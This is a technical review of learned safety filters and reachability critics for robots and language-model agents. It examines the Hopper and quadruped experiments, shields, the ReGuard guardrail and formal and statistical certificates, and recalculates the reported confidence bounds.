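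Fontanari and colleagues limit their conclusion to non-adversarial disturbances, which are what they tested. The better accuracy also took more computing time, 2.8 hours compared with 53 minutes for the drones and 8.5 hours compared with 6 minutes for the Hopper. However, more time did not improve the worst-case critic on the Hopper.

### The filter on the Hopper

The filter uses two policies. The nominal policy trained without disturbances and learned to hop fast. The backup policy trained with disturbances and less reward for speed. The network estimates the backup policy's probability of success. At each step, the filter simulates the nominal policy's next move several times and averages the network's output over the resulting states. If the average is below 0.99, the backup policy acts instead.

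Each trial started from a state with an estimated success probability above 0.99, and the robot had to move forward 6 metres without falling. Random changes to its velocity served as noise. For each of 11 random seeds, Fontanari and colleagues ran 100 trials with the filter and 100 without it under the same noise. The table gives the mean success rate ± standard deviation across seeds, in percentage points.

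| Largest noise (m/s) | With filter | Without filter | Failures removed |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.10 | 99.1% ± 1.6 | 97.1% ± 5.2 | 69% |
| 0.15 (training level) | 97.2% ± 4.2 | 90.8% ± 7.7 | 70% |
| 0.20 | 91.0% ± 8.3 | 83.1% ± 10.0 | 47% |

The filter helped at every noise level. Fontanari and colleagues note that its advantage grew from 6.4 percentage points to 7.9 at the highest level. But the share of failures it prevented fell from 70% to 47%.

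With the same network and the same threshold of 0.99, success rates ranged from 91.0% to 99.1%, depending on the noise. The network's output describes the backup policy under noise of up to 0.15 m/s, on the way to the 50-metre mark. It does not cover the mixture of two policies that controlled the robot, or the stronger noise in the 0.20 m/s trials. Trials that began in less favourable states would presumably have failed more often. All of these rates come from simulation rather than from a physical robot.

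Fontanari and colleagues openly report the gap between 99% and the measured rates. They believe it arises because the nominal policy visits states that were rare in the training data, which came from the backup policy. This is plausible because the nominal policy hops faster. The filter may also select for the network's mistakes. It lets the nominal policy act only where the estimate is high, which favors states the network overestimates, even if its errors balance out over all states. Running the backup policy many times from the states where it took over and counting its successes could test both explanations. They do not report such a test.

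### Is 97.2% really below 99%?

Across eleven seeds with 100 trials each at the training level, about 1,069 of the 1,100 trials succeeded. If the trials are treated as one sample, the 95% Wilson interval for the success rate is 96.0% to 98.0%, which excludes the 99% threshold.

This calculation assumes that every trial had the same probability of success. If so, the number of successes per seed would have a standard deviation of about 1.65. The actual figure was 4.2, so the seeds differed in something that affected the result. Fontanari and colleagues do not say what a seed changed. It cannot have been only the network, because the success rate without the filter also varied far more than expected by chance, with a standard deviation of 7.7 instead of 2.9. The seed may have changed the starting state.

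An interval that accounts for these differences treats each seed as one observation. The standard error is 4.2/√11, or about 1.27 percentage points. With 11 observations, the 95% interval extends 2.23 standard errors to each side of the mean, from 94.4% to 100%, so it includes the 99% threshold.

The appropriate interval depends on the claim. For the average over these 11 set-ups, repeated with fresh noise, pooling the trials is valid, and the filter fell short of the 99% threshold. A claim about how the filter performs on the Hopper in general also covers untested set-ups, so each seed counts as one draw from the possible set-ups, and more trials within the same seed cannot replace additional seeds.

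The second interval is approximate, because no seed can exceed 100 successes and the distribution of counts is probably skewed. Another method keeps the Wilson formula but reduces the sample size. The variance between seeds was about 6.5 times what chance would produce, so the 1,100 trials carry about as much information as 170 independent ones. This gives an interval from 93.5% to 98.8%, which just excludes 99%. With 11 seeds, the evidence that the general average is below 99% is suggestive but depends on the method. At a noise level of 0.20, the interval over seeds runs from 85% to 97%, which is clearly below 99%.

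One set-up can also perform much worse than the average. The mean was 97.2 and no seed could exceed 100, so a standard deviation of 4.2 requires at least one seed with 91 successes or fewer. If the true success probability were 99%, a result that low would occur about once in a million times. The filtered robot therefore almost certainly fell short of 99% in at least one set-up, although each trial began in a state that the network rated above 99%.

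### From one state to a whole episode

Even if the network is exact, the success rate can still fall below 99%, because small risks add up over an episode, as they do with SQRL's filter. Consider a steady robot whose backup policy would certainly succeed. The nominal policy proposes a fast hop that would leave the robot wobbling, and from there the backup policy would succeed 99% of the time, so the filter allows the hop. In the wobbling state, the filter rejects the next fast hop and the backup policy takes over. The robot falls with a probability of 1%. Otherwise it becomes steady again and the nominal policy resumes. Although every check is correct, the success rate drops to 97.0% after 3 of these cycles and 82% after 20.

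Fontanari and colleagues do not report how often control switched, or whether it ever returned to the nominal policy. If control left the nominal policy and returned about three times per trial, that would be enough to produce the rate they measured, even if the network made no errors.

It is possible to write down exactly how the risk adds up. While the backup policy acts, the average of V at the next step equals V now, so no risk accumulates. When the nominal policy acts, the expected value may drop by

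loss = V(sₜ) − E[V(sₜ₊₁)].

Summing over a run that ends in success or failure gives

Pr(failure) = 1 − V(s₀) + E[sum of the losses].

A threshold of 0.99 limits each loss to at most 0.01, but it does not limit their sum. A single permanent switch to the backup policy would not limit the sum either, because the nominal policy could have taken many small risks before the switch.

Researchers who work on shields, as they call such filters, know this problem. *Adaptive Probabilistic Shielding by Learning MDPs for Safe Reinforcement Learning* (2026) describes a shield that uses only the current state and therefore "ignores accumulated past risk". The system may then reach a state where the stated guarantee no longer holds. In *Shields to Guarantee Probabilistic Safety in MDPs*, Heck, Macák and colleagues (2026) give an example where a standard probabilistic shield allows each of two actions on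 its own, but a policy that takes both exceeds the permitted risk.

Heck and colleagues also prove that no shield can keep every policy within a limit on the probability of failure without interfering with some safe policies. In their example, the limit is 50%, and a system moves at random to one of two states. Each state offers a harmless action and one that leads to certain failure. A policy that takes the dangerous action in only one of the states fails half the time, which is within the limit, while a policy that takes it in both always fails. The shield's decision depends only on the state the system reached, so it can't distinguish between the two policies. It must either block the dangerous action in one of the states, which interferes with a safe policy, or allow the policy that always fails.

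A shield that is allowed to be stricter than necessary can bound the risk of an episode by keeping a running total of the losses. Suppose V(s₀) is 0.995 and the filter allows a nominal action only while the total stays within 0.005. If the values are exact, the episode then succeeds with a probability of at least 99%, however often control switches. *ProSh* (2025) uses a related method, which pairs each state with a risk budget that is updated at every step. Its budget is an expected discounted cost, so it would have to be converted further to give the probability of failure.

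With fixed step budgets like those of Goodall and Belardinelli, a 1% total chance of failure over 500 steps leaves 0.002% for each step. The filter's threshold would have to be 0.99998 instead of 0.99. Confirming by simulation that a single state meets this threshold would take about 150,000 runs without a failure.

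## Claims based on trials with robots and language-model agents

Fontanari and colleagues could run thousands of trials because their robot existed only in a simulator. A physical robot may move differently from its simulated version. Each physical trial also takes time and can damage hardware, so researchers usually report only tens of them. Trials of software agents take less time and don't risk hardware, but engineers also have to simulate the people who use the agents.

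### A running robot and about 30 trials

*Agile But Safe* describes a four-legged robot, the Unitree Go1, that runs among obstacles at up to 3.1 metres per second. An agile policy controls the running, and a recovery policy takes over in dangerous moments. The output of a reach-avoid value network determines which one acts. In the sign convention used here, the agile policy keeps control while the value is above 0.05.

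After finishing the agile policy, the researchers ran it 200,000 times in simulation and trained the network on those runs. The network receives the robot's velocity and rotation, the position of the goal, and the distances to obstacles along 11 rays. It does not receive joint positions, so it gives the same value to two states that differ only in joint positions.

The raw safety margin was 1 without a collision and −1 with one. The researchers relabelled the last ten time steps of each run that ended in a collision so that the margin fell gradually from 0.8 to −1. This reduced collisions from 14.7% to 5.7% in their tests. However, the relabelled margin depends on what happened later in the run, so it is no longer a distance to failure measurable from the state.

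The simulated tests used eight obstacles in a smaller area than in training. Each controller was trained with three random seeds, and the reported results are from 10,000 random episodes. The third controller in the table learned to run under a safety constraint, without a separate switch.

| Controller | Reached the goal | Collided | Ran out of time |
|---|---|---|---|
| Agile policy with switch | 79.1% | 5.7% | 15.2% |
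| Agile policy alone | 77.3% | 21.7% | 1.0% |
| Constrained policy | 77.4% | 9.1% | 13.5% |

The switch prevented about three quarters of the collisions. Most of that drop was matched by a rise in timeouts, since the share of runs that reached the goal rose by only 1.8 percentage points. The paper's claim of a substantial improvement in safety is accurate.

Changing the threshold had little effect. The collision rate stayed between 4.3% and 5.8% at four settings from 0.001 to 0.1. Most of the remaining collisions therefore probably don't come from values just on the wrong side of zero. They may come from the recovery policy, whose success the network does not predict. Once the value drops, the software searches for a velocity that the network rates as safe and assumes that the recovery policy can reach it in time.

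The researchers ran the physical robot ten times in each of three places: a dim corridor, a furnished hall and a playground. It succeeded in 9 or 10 runs in each place. At 95% confidence, the failure probability could be as high as 26% where all ten runs succeeded, and 39% where nine did. The paper mentions one collision, in the corridor, where the vision system missed an object. If that was the only collision in all 30 runs, and the three places are treated as one population, the collision probability could be as high as 15% at the same confidence level. At the simulated collision rate of 5.7%, 30 runs would produce at most one collision about half the time. The physical trials are therefore consistent with the simulated rate, but also with much lower and much higher rates.

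The paper's title calls the locomotion "collision-free", which describes the goal, but the robot's measured collision rate was not zero. The evidence supports a claim about the probability of collision in the tested obstacle layouts and places, but not a worst-case guarantee. The paper lists situations in which the robot would fail. For example, the network learned from static obstacles, so an object that moves faster than the recovery policy can run may hit the robot.

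### What a randomised simulator averages over

No simulator matches a real robot exactly, so engineers often use domain randomisation, varying the simulator's physical parameters from run to run. To train its agile policy, *Agile But Safe* varied friction by a factor of almost three, changed the robot's mass by up to 1.5 kilograms, added errors to its joint positions and applied random torques to the motors. When the policy was trained without the random torques, the real robot hit its head on the ground while running.

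Randomisation can thus make a policy work on more robots, but it does not make a critic's value a worst-case margin. Suppose that 95% of simulated floors have good grip and 5% are icy, and that the critic cannot observe which floor the robot is on. On a floor with good grip, the lowest margin is 1 metre. On ice, the robot always slides into a wall, for a margin of −1 metre. If the critic learns the average over complete runs, its output is

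0.95 × 1 + 0.05 × (−1) = 0.90.

This is a comfortable margin, but the average combines robots that never fail with robots on the icy floor, which crash every time. Even the correct probability of safety, 95%, applies only to a robot on a randomly chosen floor, since the probability for any particular floor is either 0 or 1.

Friction, mass and sensor errors may stay the same for a robot's whole working life. Ten runs without a failure by one robot on one floor are therefore good evidence only about that robot on that floor, and are close to a single observation about other robots and floors. Wind that changes between runs is different, because one robot will experience many kinds of wind.

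One-step training can also spread an averaged failure probability to states where it is wrong. Suppose equal numbers of robots with worn feet and new feet go through a doorway, with the worn robots always approaching from the left and the others from the right. All the worn robots fall after the doorway, and none of the others do. A failure-indicator critic whose input doesn't include wear learns a failure probability of 0.5 at the doorway. One-step training then propagates 0.5 back to both approaches, even though the correct values are 1 on the left and 0 on the right. Targets from complete runs would give the correct values.

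Widening the ranges of the physical parameters changes the average the critic learns, but training still doesn't search for the worst case. The robot in *Agile But Safe* has 12 joints. If friction, mass and the 12 joint errors vary independently, the chance that all 14 are in their most harmful tenth is 1 in 100 trillion. The 200,000 training runs would almost certainly not include that combination, so even a critic that learned the minimum over all of them would miss it. The paper describes the obstacle layout for those runs but does not specify whether the physical parameters varied, so the critic may have learned about one simulated robot or an average over many.

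The researchers also filmed the robot on snow and with a 12-kilogram payload, eight times the largest mass they added in training. This shows that the robot can succeed under that load, but the researchers give no success rate.

### Critics trained against a learned adversary

A worst-case claim requires a search for harmful disturbances. ISAACS, a method from Hsu, Nguyen and Fisac (2023), trains a controller and an adversary to play the kind of worst-case game that Akametalu and colleagues describe. *Gameplay Filters* (Nguyen and colleagues, 2024) also uses the trained adversary while the robot operates. The filter simulates the fallback policy against that adversary before accepting an action.

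In the example with the icy floor, an adversary that could choose the friction would choose ice, and the critic would learn −1 instead of 0.90. This works only if the adversary finds the ice. For a fixed controller, let m(d) be the lowest margin against a disturbance policy d, and let d̂ be the adversary that training produced. Then

min over all permitted d of m(d) ≤ m(d̂).

The margin measured against the learned adversary can overstate the worst-case margin but never understate it. A negative margin proves that the controller can fail in the simulator, because the adversary has found a disturbance that defeats it, while a positive margin shows only that this adversary did not find one.

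Training can miss the worst disturbance. Suppose the adversary pushes a robot sideways. Without a push, the margin is 1. A push to the left lowers it steadily, to 0.4 at full force. A gentle push to the right helps the robot and raises the margin to 1.2, but a full push to the right knocks it over and lowers the margin to −0.5. An adversary that starts with no push and improves in small steps will settle on a full push to the left, where the margin is 0.4. Training has then converged, because no small change makes the push more harmful. The true worst-case margin is still −0.5.

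This limitation matters for *MAGICS* (2024), which presents a training method of this type with a convergence proof. *Turning Safety into Competence* (2026) builds its filters with MAGICS and states that the method converges to "a local minimax solution". In such a solution, as with the push to the left, small changes to the disturbance don't make it more harmful, but a very different disturbance might. *MAGICS* correctly limits its convergence claim to "approximate robust safety analysis". *Turning Safety into Competence* says that its filter simulates "the worst-case opponent action". This should be read as the trained opponent's action, since the paper also calls the method an approximation to an analysis that would yield a perfect filter.

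The attack–defence game of Hsu and colleagues showed how much a trained opponent can miss, and Fontanari and colleagues suspected the same problem in their Hopper test. *MADR* (2025), which introduces a competing method, adds that ISAACS can be unstable or need many samples in complex domains. It also calls ISAACS too conservative, because the adversary optimizes its disturbances against a given controller. That optimization makes the result cautious if it succeeds, but it may fail if training is unstable.

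*Winning a Won Game* (2026) reports one of the larger tests against a learned adversary. A four-legged Unitree Go2 robot had to jump across a 25-centimetre gap, land safely and stay safe afterwards. The adversary could push any part of the robot's torso in any direction with up to 30 newtons of force. The safety margin was the smallest of the normalised margins for trunk height, body tilt and force on parts other than the feet.

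The researchers ran 1,000 simulated episodes with each of three filters. A filter that only avoided failure rarely let the robot complete the jump. A reach-avoid filter often got it across but left it vulnerable during and after the landing. Their own filter, which also required continued safety, succeeded significantly more often than either. The test supports this comparison, which is the main result.

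The test doesn't establish a worst-case guarantee. If a filter had no failures in 1,000 episodes, its failure probability against this adversary would be at most 0.3%, at 95% confidence. That limit wouldn't apply to an adversary that pushed differently. The researchers also include the pushes to reduce the effect of differences between the simulator and the real robot. This can work for some differences, such as extra load, because a steady downward push of 30 newtons is much like adding 3 kilograms. But no push on the torso reproduces a sensor error in the gap's position.

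*Winning a Won Game* and *MAGICS* also report tests on physical robots. *MAGICS* tested its controller on a four-legged robot subjected to tugging forces and reports that it was consistently more robust than a controller trained without an adversary. Tests of this kind can support a claim about relative performance. However, the experimenters chose which tugs to apply, and these may not have included the most harmful force within the bound.

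### A probability constraint on a humanoid and a drone

Mestres, Gabbita and colleagues (2026), in *Towards Probabilistically Safe Reinforcement Learning*, state a probability claim in full. If C is the set of allowed states, they require

Pr(sₜ is in C for all t from 0 to T) ≥ 1 − δ.

The formula fixes the horizon T and δ, the permitted probability of a violation. This probability is taken over random starting states, actions and transitions. Mestres and colleagues chose δ = 0.1 for a Unitree G1 humanoid and δ = 0.05 for a small Crazyflie drone.

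Training directly with this constraint tended to stall learning, so they instead assigned a cost of 1 − δ/(T + 1) to each step outside C and about −δ/(T + 1) to each step inside it, and required the expected total cost to be at most zero. Without discounting, this keeps the expected number of unsafe steps to at most δ. Every run with a violation has at least one unsafe step, so the probability of a violation is also at most δ.

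With discounting, late violations count for less. Mestres and colleagues prove that the probability of a violation is then at most δκ, where

κ = (1 − γᵀ⁺¹) / ((T + 1)(1 − γ)γᵀ).

The experiments used γ = 0.99 and simulated episodes of 10 seconds. The humanoid's policy acts 50 times a second. Over one second, the formula limits the probability of a violation to 13%, close to the intended 10%. Over the whole episode of 500 steps, κ is about 30, so the limit is 300%, which doesn't restrict the probability at all. The drone's policy acts 100 times a second, so its limit over a whole episode is even higher. A γ of 0.99 is too far from 1 for episodes of this length, although Mestres and colleagues are right that the violation caused by discounting vanishes as γ approaches 1.

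Their software may enforce a better limit than this formula suggests. It estimates the cost by averaging over short segments, which are 24 steps long for two of the humanoid tasks and the drone. If the segments come evenly from all parts of the episodes, late violations count about as much as early ones. An average cost of zero would then limit unsafe steps to a share of roughly δ/(T + 1), which again limits the violation probability to about δ. Mestres and colleagues do not make this argument, and it would hold only if the trained policy satisfied the constraint.

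Another theorem covers safety during training. It limits the constraint violation after each update, with high probability, to a combination of sampling error and bias in the estimates. The number of simulated runs it requires per update grows with the number of weights in the policy network. For crawling and squatting, the connections between the hidden layers alone have about 164,000 weights, and training took at least 6,000 updates. Covering 6,000 updates with 95% confidence would require about 8 million runs per update, even if the error in the gradient could be as large as the bound on each of its entries. A smaller error would require more runs. The experiments used 4,096 parallel simulations.

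Mestres and colleagues state that their experiments do not meet the theorem's requirements for the number of runs and the size of the updates. They also say that they have no tight bounds on the bias and that the height constraint in the crawling task changed during training. Their claim that the method bounds violations under the theorem's assumptions is correct, but repeating it as a property of the humanoid omits those assumptions.

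In simulation, they trained each method with five random seeds and randomised friction, pushes on the body, and errors in the centre of mass and joint sensors. They plot the share of episodes with at least one violation, which is the right quantity to compare with δ. Their method had substantially fewer violations than standard reinforcement learning with the same reward. On the squatting task, the standard method was about as safe only with a well-chosen penalty for unsafe states. The results support these claims about relative safety.

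In the physical demonstrations, the humanoid crawls and squats within its height limits, and the drone avoids two approaching obstacles. Mestres and colleagues give no trial counts or failure rates. The demonstrations therefore support the claim that the policies work on real robots without further training, but they do not test whether violations occur in at most 10% or 5% of episodes.

Such a test would take the humanoid under five minutes, because it would need only 29 episodes in a row without a violation, at 10 seconds each. If its violation probability were above 10%, it would have less than a 5% chance of completing that many. For the drone, where the figure is 5% instead of 10%, 59 such episodes would be enough, or just under ten minutes of flight. The starting states and obstacles would have to vary as they did in simulation, and the result would still apply mainly to the robot tested.

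### A safety filter for language-model agents

A language-model agent acts by writing text, which might choose a steering direction, click a button on a web page or give advice to a person. *From Refusal to Recovery* (Pandya, Bland and colleagues, 2025) applies the discounted safety Bellman equation to such agents. Most existing guardrails block text that looks dangerous. The paper's guardrail, ReGuard, is instead a small language model (Llama-3.2-1B) trained to predict whether an action will lead to a later failure and, if so, to choose a safer one.

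They tested it on three simulated tasks:

| Task | State | Safety margin | Influences outside ReGuard's control |
|---|---|---|---|
| Steering a car past two obstacles | Position and heading | Distance to the nearest obstacle or road edge | None described; the physics is deterministic |
| Keeping a shopping cart within budget | The shop's page and the cart | Budget minus cart total | None described |
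| Advising a driver | Position and heading, and the driver's own state | As for steering | The driver's response |

ReGuard reads a text description of the state, such as the distances and angles to the obstacles, instead of observing the state directly, and one description may fit several states. Pandya and colleagues mention that a robust version would have to keep all of those states safe, but they use a single estimate. None of the tasks has an adversary, so a worst-case interpretation would apply at most to the deterministic tasks.

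In the driving task, ReGuard reached the goal in 77.3% of runs and failed in 18.8%. GPT-5 with minimal thinking failed in 59.4%, and the other general-purpose models in the comparison failed more often. All of these models date from 2025 or earlier. Pandya and colleagues trained a reference controller that could observe the exact state. It failed in 13.2% of runs, so some runs may have started in positions where no controller could avoid failure. They do not state the number of runs, so readers can't calculate confidence intervals for these rates.

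They also checked ReGuard's predictions about its own recovery policy. ReGuard flagged only 56% of the proposed actions that would lead to a failure despite the recovery policy, and approved the rest. They acknowledge that ReGuard overestimates its ability to recover. The physics is deterministic, so this error does not come from averaging over random transitions. A positive output from this network therefore does not guarantee safety, even in the simulator where it was trained.

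The shopping task used eight starting carts, a budget of $50 and at most five removals. ReGuard kept seven of the eight carts within budget, as did GPT-4o. The same small model without the safety training kept five within budget, so ReGuard's advantage over it was two carts. If the eight carts were a random sample, ReGuard's one failure would be compatible with a failure probability of up to 47%, at 95% confidence.

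### From two simulated drivers to other users

The driving-advice task gives the clearest indication of how far these rates might apply to other people. Another language model, Llama-3.1-8B, played the driver. In one version it had no special instructions. In the other, it followed advice only if it sounded urgent, and otherwise chose a different direction. ReGuard gave advice either at every step or only when it classified the driver's intended action as unsafe.

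| Simulated driver | ReGuard's role | Failures in the comparison | Failures with ReGuard |
|---|---|---|---|
| No special instructions | Advice at every step | 16.6% (untrained adviser) | 15.1% |
| Responds only to urgency | Advice at every step | 56.7% (untrained adviser) | 46.5% |
| No special instructions | Advice when needed | 54.7% (driver alone) | 25.4% |
| Responds only to urgency | Advice when needed | 67.8% (driver alone) | 57.1% |

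It is accurate to say that ReGuard had fewer failures in all four comparisons in these simulations. But when it advised at every step, changing only the driver's instructions tripled its failure rate, from 15.1% to 46.5%. An equal mixture of the two drivers would give a rate of 30.8%, which is not the failure rate with either driver.

ReGuard also had help that it would not have with a real driver. Its prompt contained the correct steering direction, taken from the reference controller. For the driver who responded only to urgency, the prompt also said the advice had to sound urgent. ReGuard only had to persuade the driver, and almost half of the runs still failed. A real driver might be distracted, misunderstand the advice or distrust it, and no prompt would describe that driver in advance. Two simulated drivers are too few to estimate a failure rate for people in general, however many runs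 each one completes.

The driving simulator had two obstacles in fixed positions, so its results do not show how often ReGuard would fail on a different road. The shopping results come from one simulated site and one budget. They do not give a failure rate for agents that edit files or send money, tasks that would need a different margin. Pandya and colleagues say that their method needs a simulator that reliably indicates whether an outcome was safe, and that many areas still lack one.

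Pandya and colleagues write in their abstract that such guardrails can "reliably steer LLM agents clear of catastrophic outcomes". A system that fails in 18.8% of runs has about an 88% chance of failing at least once in ten independent runs, so "reliably" is too strong. They also say that ReGuard is safer than existing guardrails, but in their driving comparison, a guardrail that stopped the simulation when it detected danger had the lowest failure rate. They object that a moving car cannot stop existing. That is a fair reason to prefer the success rate for the driving task, although an agent about to place an order often can stop.

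In an appendix, Pandya and colleagues state that they give no formal guarantee of safety. They add that statistical methods could provide one for a trained controller, but their experiments do not include such methods.

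## Claims backed by a separate certificate

A certificate is a proof or statistical bound from a check that is separate from training. Pandya and colleagues mention statistical methods that would produce one but do not apply them. Because the check does not rely on training having succeeded, a stronger claim can be justified even for a critic that learned an average. The claim covers only what the check examined, such as a box of states, a set of disturbances or a distribution of starting states.

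### A proof for every state in a box

A solver can sometimes bound a critic's error for every state in a region. Suppose the critic's output never differs from the true value by more than 0.2 throughout that region. A state with an output of 0.15 could then have a true value of −0.05, so the threshold for calling a state safe must rise from 0 to 0.2.

| Network's output | Possible true values | Conclusion |
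|---|---|---|
| 0.35 | 0.15 to 0.55 | Safe |
| 0.15 | −0.05 to 0.35 | Undecided |
| −0.10 | −0.30 to 0.10 | Undecided |
| −0.30 | −0.50 to −0.10 | Unsafe |

The states with outputs of at least 0.2 form an inner enclosure, which contains only safe states. Those with outputs of at least −0.2 form an outer enclosure, which contains every safe state.

*Certifying Hamilton-Jacobi Reachability Learned via Reinforcement Learning* (Solanki, El-Hajj and colleagues, 2026) applies this idea to reaching a target. In the sign convention used here, the system earns a reward inside the target and nothing outside it, and later rewards count for less, so the true value is positive exactly when the system can reach the target. The paper gives two ways to bound the network's error.

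One route checks the Bellman equation. Let the residual r be the largest amount by which one update would change the network's output in any state, and let e be the largest difference between V̂ and V. Because the update shrinks differences by the factor γ,

e ≤ r + γe, and so e ≤ r / (1 − γ).

In the test, a time step of 0.05 seconds makes γ about 0.951, so the error in the value could be up to 20.5 times the residual. To get an error bound of 0.2 this way, the residual would have to stay below 0.0098. This method also assumes that the system cannot leave the region within one time step.

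The other route is to check the differential equation that the value satisfies in continuous time. If the residual of that equation is at most r and the discount rate is λ per second, the error is at most the larger of r/λ and the error with no time remaining.

Both routes require proof that a residual stays below a limit in every state of the region. Solanki and colleagues use a satisfiability solver, a program that looks for values that make a formula true, to search for a state where the residual exceeds the limit. If the solver proves that no such state exists, the limit holds throughout the region. If it finds a possible violation, engineers can add that state to the training data and try again, though the network may never pass.

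They tested the differential-equation route on a double integrator like that of Yu and colleagues, with acceleration between −1 and 1 and position and velocity both between −2.5 and 2.5. They rewrote the network, which had two hidden layers of 40 units, as an exact formula for the solver. The solver established that the residual was at most 0.1 throughout this region, to a precision of 10⁻⁸. Because λ was 1, this corresponds to a value error of at most 0.1. A separate numerical solution differed from the network by only about 0.01.

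This result bounds the residual, but an infinite-horizon problem like this one also requires a bound on the error at the boundary. Solanki and colleagues mention this requirement but do not report checking it. For example, if a point drifts right at speed 1 through a box with no reward anywhere, its true value is 0, but Ce^(λx) also satisfies the differential equation exactly for any number C. A network that learned this function would have no residual but could have an arbitrarily large error. The double integrator can also leave its box. From position 2.4 and velocity 2, it leaves whatever the controller does, which rules out the Bellman route for this box as well. The abstract's claim of "provably correct inner and outer" enclosures is therefore stronger than the reported check supports.

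Even with the boundary check, the outer enclosure would contain every state in the box. Rewards are never negative, so the true value is never below 0, and a network within 0.1 of it never outputs less than −0.1. The certificate could therefore prove that the system can reach a target, but not that it can't. If the target were a failure set, the certificate could not prove that the system is safe.

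The inner enclosure would be limited too. The largest reward is 0.5, so a state from which the system needs t seconds to reach the target has a value of at most 0.5e^(−t). This bound falls below 0.1 after 1.6 seconds, so even an exact network would leave undecided any state that needs longer.

The proof applies to a system with two state variables, known equations of motion and no disturbance. It would no longer hold if wind pushed the point or if the real acceleration limit were lower. Solanki and colleagues do not report the solver's running time.

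### A worst-case check around one state

Li and colleagues certify a small ball of states at a time, against every disturbance up to a stated size. Their method starts from the learned policy and does not depend on the critic's value being correct. They note that training often stops at a suboptimal solution even when the error in the Bellman equation is close to zero.

Their faster check uses Lipschitz constants. A function's Lipschitz constant limits how much its output can change for a given change in its input. If the constant is 2, moving the input by 0.1 moves the output by at most 0.2. The check has four steps:

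1. Simulate the learned policy without disturbance for T time steps and record its actions.
2. Work out how far a disturbed system could be from this run if it repeated the same actions. If the start is known to within ε, the distance is at most D₀ = ε at first and then Dₜ₊₁ = L·Dₜ + K·d. Here L and K are the Lipschitz constants of the motion with respect to the state and the disturbance, and d is the largest disturbance.
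3. At each step, lower the simulated safety and target margins by Dₜ times their own Lipschitz constants.
4. Certify the ball if, at some step, the lowered target margin is positive and no lowered safety margin has reached zero by then.

Fontanari and colleagues took the moving point in their introductory example, x′ = 1.01x + 0.01(u + w), from this paper, where the disturbance w is at most 0.5 in either direction instead of 4. The target again lies between −2, where the point fails, and −1. Suppose the point starts at −0.5, its position is known to within 0.05, and the policy always applies the strongest pull towards the target, u = −1. After 46 steps, the simulated point is at −1.371 and D is 0.369, so the real point must be between −1.740 and −1.002, which is inside the target. The same calculation shows that the real point stays above −2 at every earlier step, so the check succeeds.

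With a starting uncertainty of 0.1 instead of 0.05, the check fails at every step because the range of possible positions never fits inside the target. Even when the start is known exactly, the check cannot certify any start above −0.25, although the true reach-avoid set extends up to 0.5. The uncertainty keeps growing because the recorded actions do not respond to the disturbance. The proof covers only a controller that repeats those actions. A policy that observes the point and corrects its course will often do better, but it needs its own proof.

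The growth of D also limits the check's horizon. With L = 1.05, a starting uncertainty of 0.1 grows to 0.21 after 15 steps, even without a disturbance. With L = 1.2, it grows to 1.5.

The other check replaces part of this calculation with second-order cone programs, a type of optimisation problem whose true minimum a solver can find efficiently. At each step, the programs find the lowest value of each target and safety condition over a set that contains every state the disturbed system could have reached. This avoids lowering the margins by a general Lipschitz constant. The result can be less conservative if the programs represent the conditions exactly, but it takes longer to compute.

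Li and colleagues ran both checks ten times a second for balls of radius 0.1. They tested a drone race with 12 state variables and a 15-step horizon, and a simulated motorway manoeuvre with 10 variables and a 30-step horizon. In simulations with random disturbances, the learned policy succeeded from 88.9% of starts in the learned set for the drone and 99.2% for the car. It succeeded every time on both systems from starts that the cone programs certified.

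They also flew real drones from 50 certified starts, and all 50 flights succeeded, not counting "a few crashes" that they attributed to low batteries or motion-capture failures. Excluding those crashes is reasonable in a test of the certificate, which covers only the other drone's uncertain acceleration, but a claim about how often the drones crash would have to include them. Even without them, 50 successes are compatible with a failure probability of up to 5.8%, at 95% confidence.

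The certificate therefore supports a worst-case claim for the states in the ball until the system reaches the target. It is void if a disturbance exceeds its bound, the Lipschitz constants are too low, or the position error exceeds the ball's radius. A flat battery also voids it because the equations of motion assume that the motors work.

### Counting failures inside a learned safe set

A statistical check gives up the claim about every state and instead limits the share of states that are unsafe. Lin and Bansal (2023), in *Verification of Neural Reachable Tubes via Scenario Optimization and Conformal Prediction*, draw N states independently from a learned safe set and simulate the learned policy from each. If k runs fail, they choose two small numbers ε and β that satisfy

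Σᵢ₌₀ᵏ C(N, i) εⁱ (1 − ε)ᴺ⁻ⁱ ≤ β,

where C(N, i) is the number of ways to choose i runs out of N. The left side is the probability of seeing at most k failures if a share ε of the set were unsafe. With probability at least 1 − β, the unsafe share is then at most ε. For k = 0 and β = 5%, this is the 3/n rule for clean records.

The bound ε limits the share of states in the set that are unsafe, while β is the chance that the bound is wrong because the sample was unrepresentative. In one test, 731 of 3,684,118 runs failed, so at 90% confidence (β = 0.1) at least 99.979% of the set is safe. Lowering β to 10⁻¹⁶ raises ε only from 0.021% to 0.027%. Because a sample this large allows very high confidence with little change in ε, readers learn little about safety from a report that gives only the confidence. In a figure caption, Lin and Bansal themselves describe the 99.979% as a level of "confidence",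 although it is a lower bound on the share of safe states.

Conformal prediction, which uses errors on held-out data to decide how far to trust a model's predictions, gives the same bound as the scenario calculation. Its common "split" form provably reduces to that calculation. Listing both methods as separate evidence therefore doesn't strengthen a claim if they use the same samples.

The bound requires independent samples from a stated distribution over the learned safe set, and it applies to that distribution. Suppose 0.02% of the set is unsafe, and all the unsafe states lie in a region that makes up 0.1% of the set. A fifth of that region is then unsafe, so cars that have to pass through it would face a much higher risk than the bound.

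The systems are also deterministic and free of disturbances, so one simulation is enough to determine whether a state is safe under the policy. The largest had nine variables, with three cars avoiding one another. Lin and Bansal trained the networks directly on the Hamilton–Jacobi equation instead of by reinforcement learning, but the check works for any value function and policy.

### Moving the threshold to allow for errors

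Simulated failures can also be used to set the safety threshold. An earlier method by the same authors looks for the highest network output among states from which the policy fails, and accepts only states with higher outputs. This adjusts the threshold in the same way as moving it from 0 to 0.2, but the error is estimated from a finite sample, so the guarantee is statistical. The method is sensitive to outliers, because one badly misjudged state can raise the threshold enough to exclude many safe states.

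Lin and Bansal let some failures remain and account for them in ε. For the three cars, this increased the volume of the accepted set from 0.56 to 0.81, while the guaranteed safe share fell from 99.999% to 99.974%. Anyone deciding whether the larger set justifies the weaker guarantee has both numbers, but the decision also depends on how harmful a collision would be.

They can also correct the network itself. They simulate its policy from many states, retrain the network to predict the lowest margin in each run, and give errors on the cautious side only a thousandth of the usual weight. The check then runs on the corrected network. With ε = 0.01% and β = 10⁻¹⁶, the accepted volume changed as follows:

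| System | State variables | Before correction | After correction |
|---|---|---|---|
| Three cars | 9 | 0.782 | 0.800 |
| Rocket landing | 6 | 0.334 | 0.366 |
| Rocket landing with no-go zones | 6 | 0 | 0.19 |

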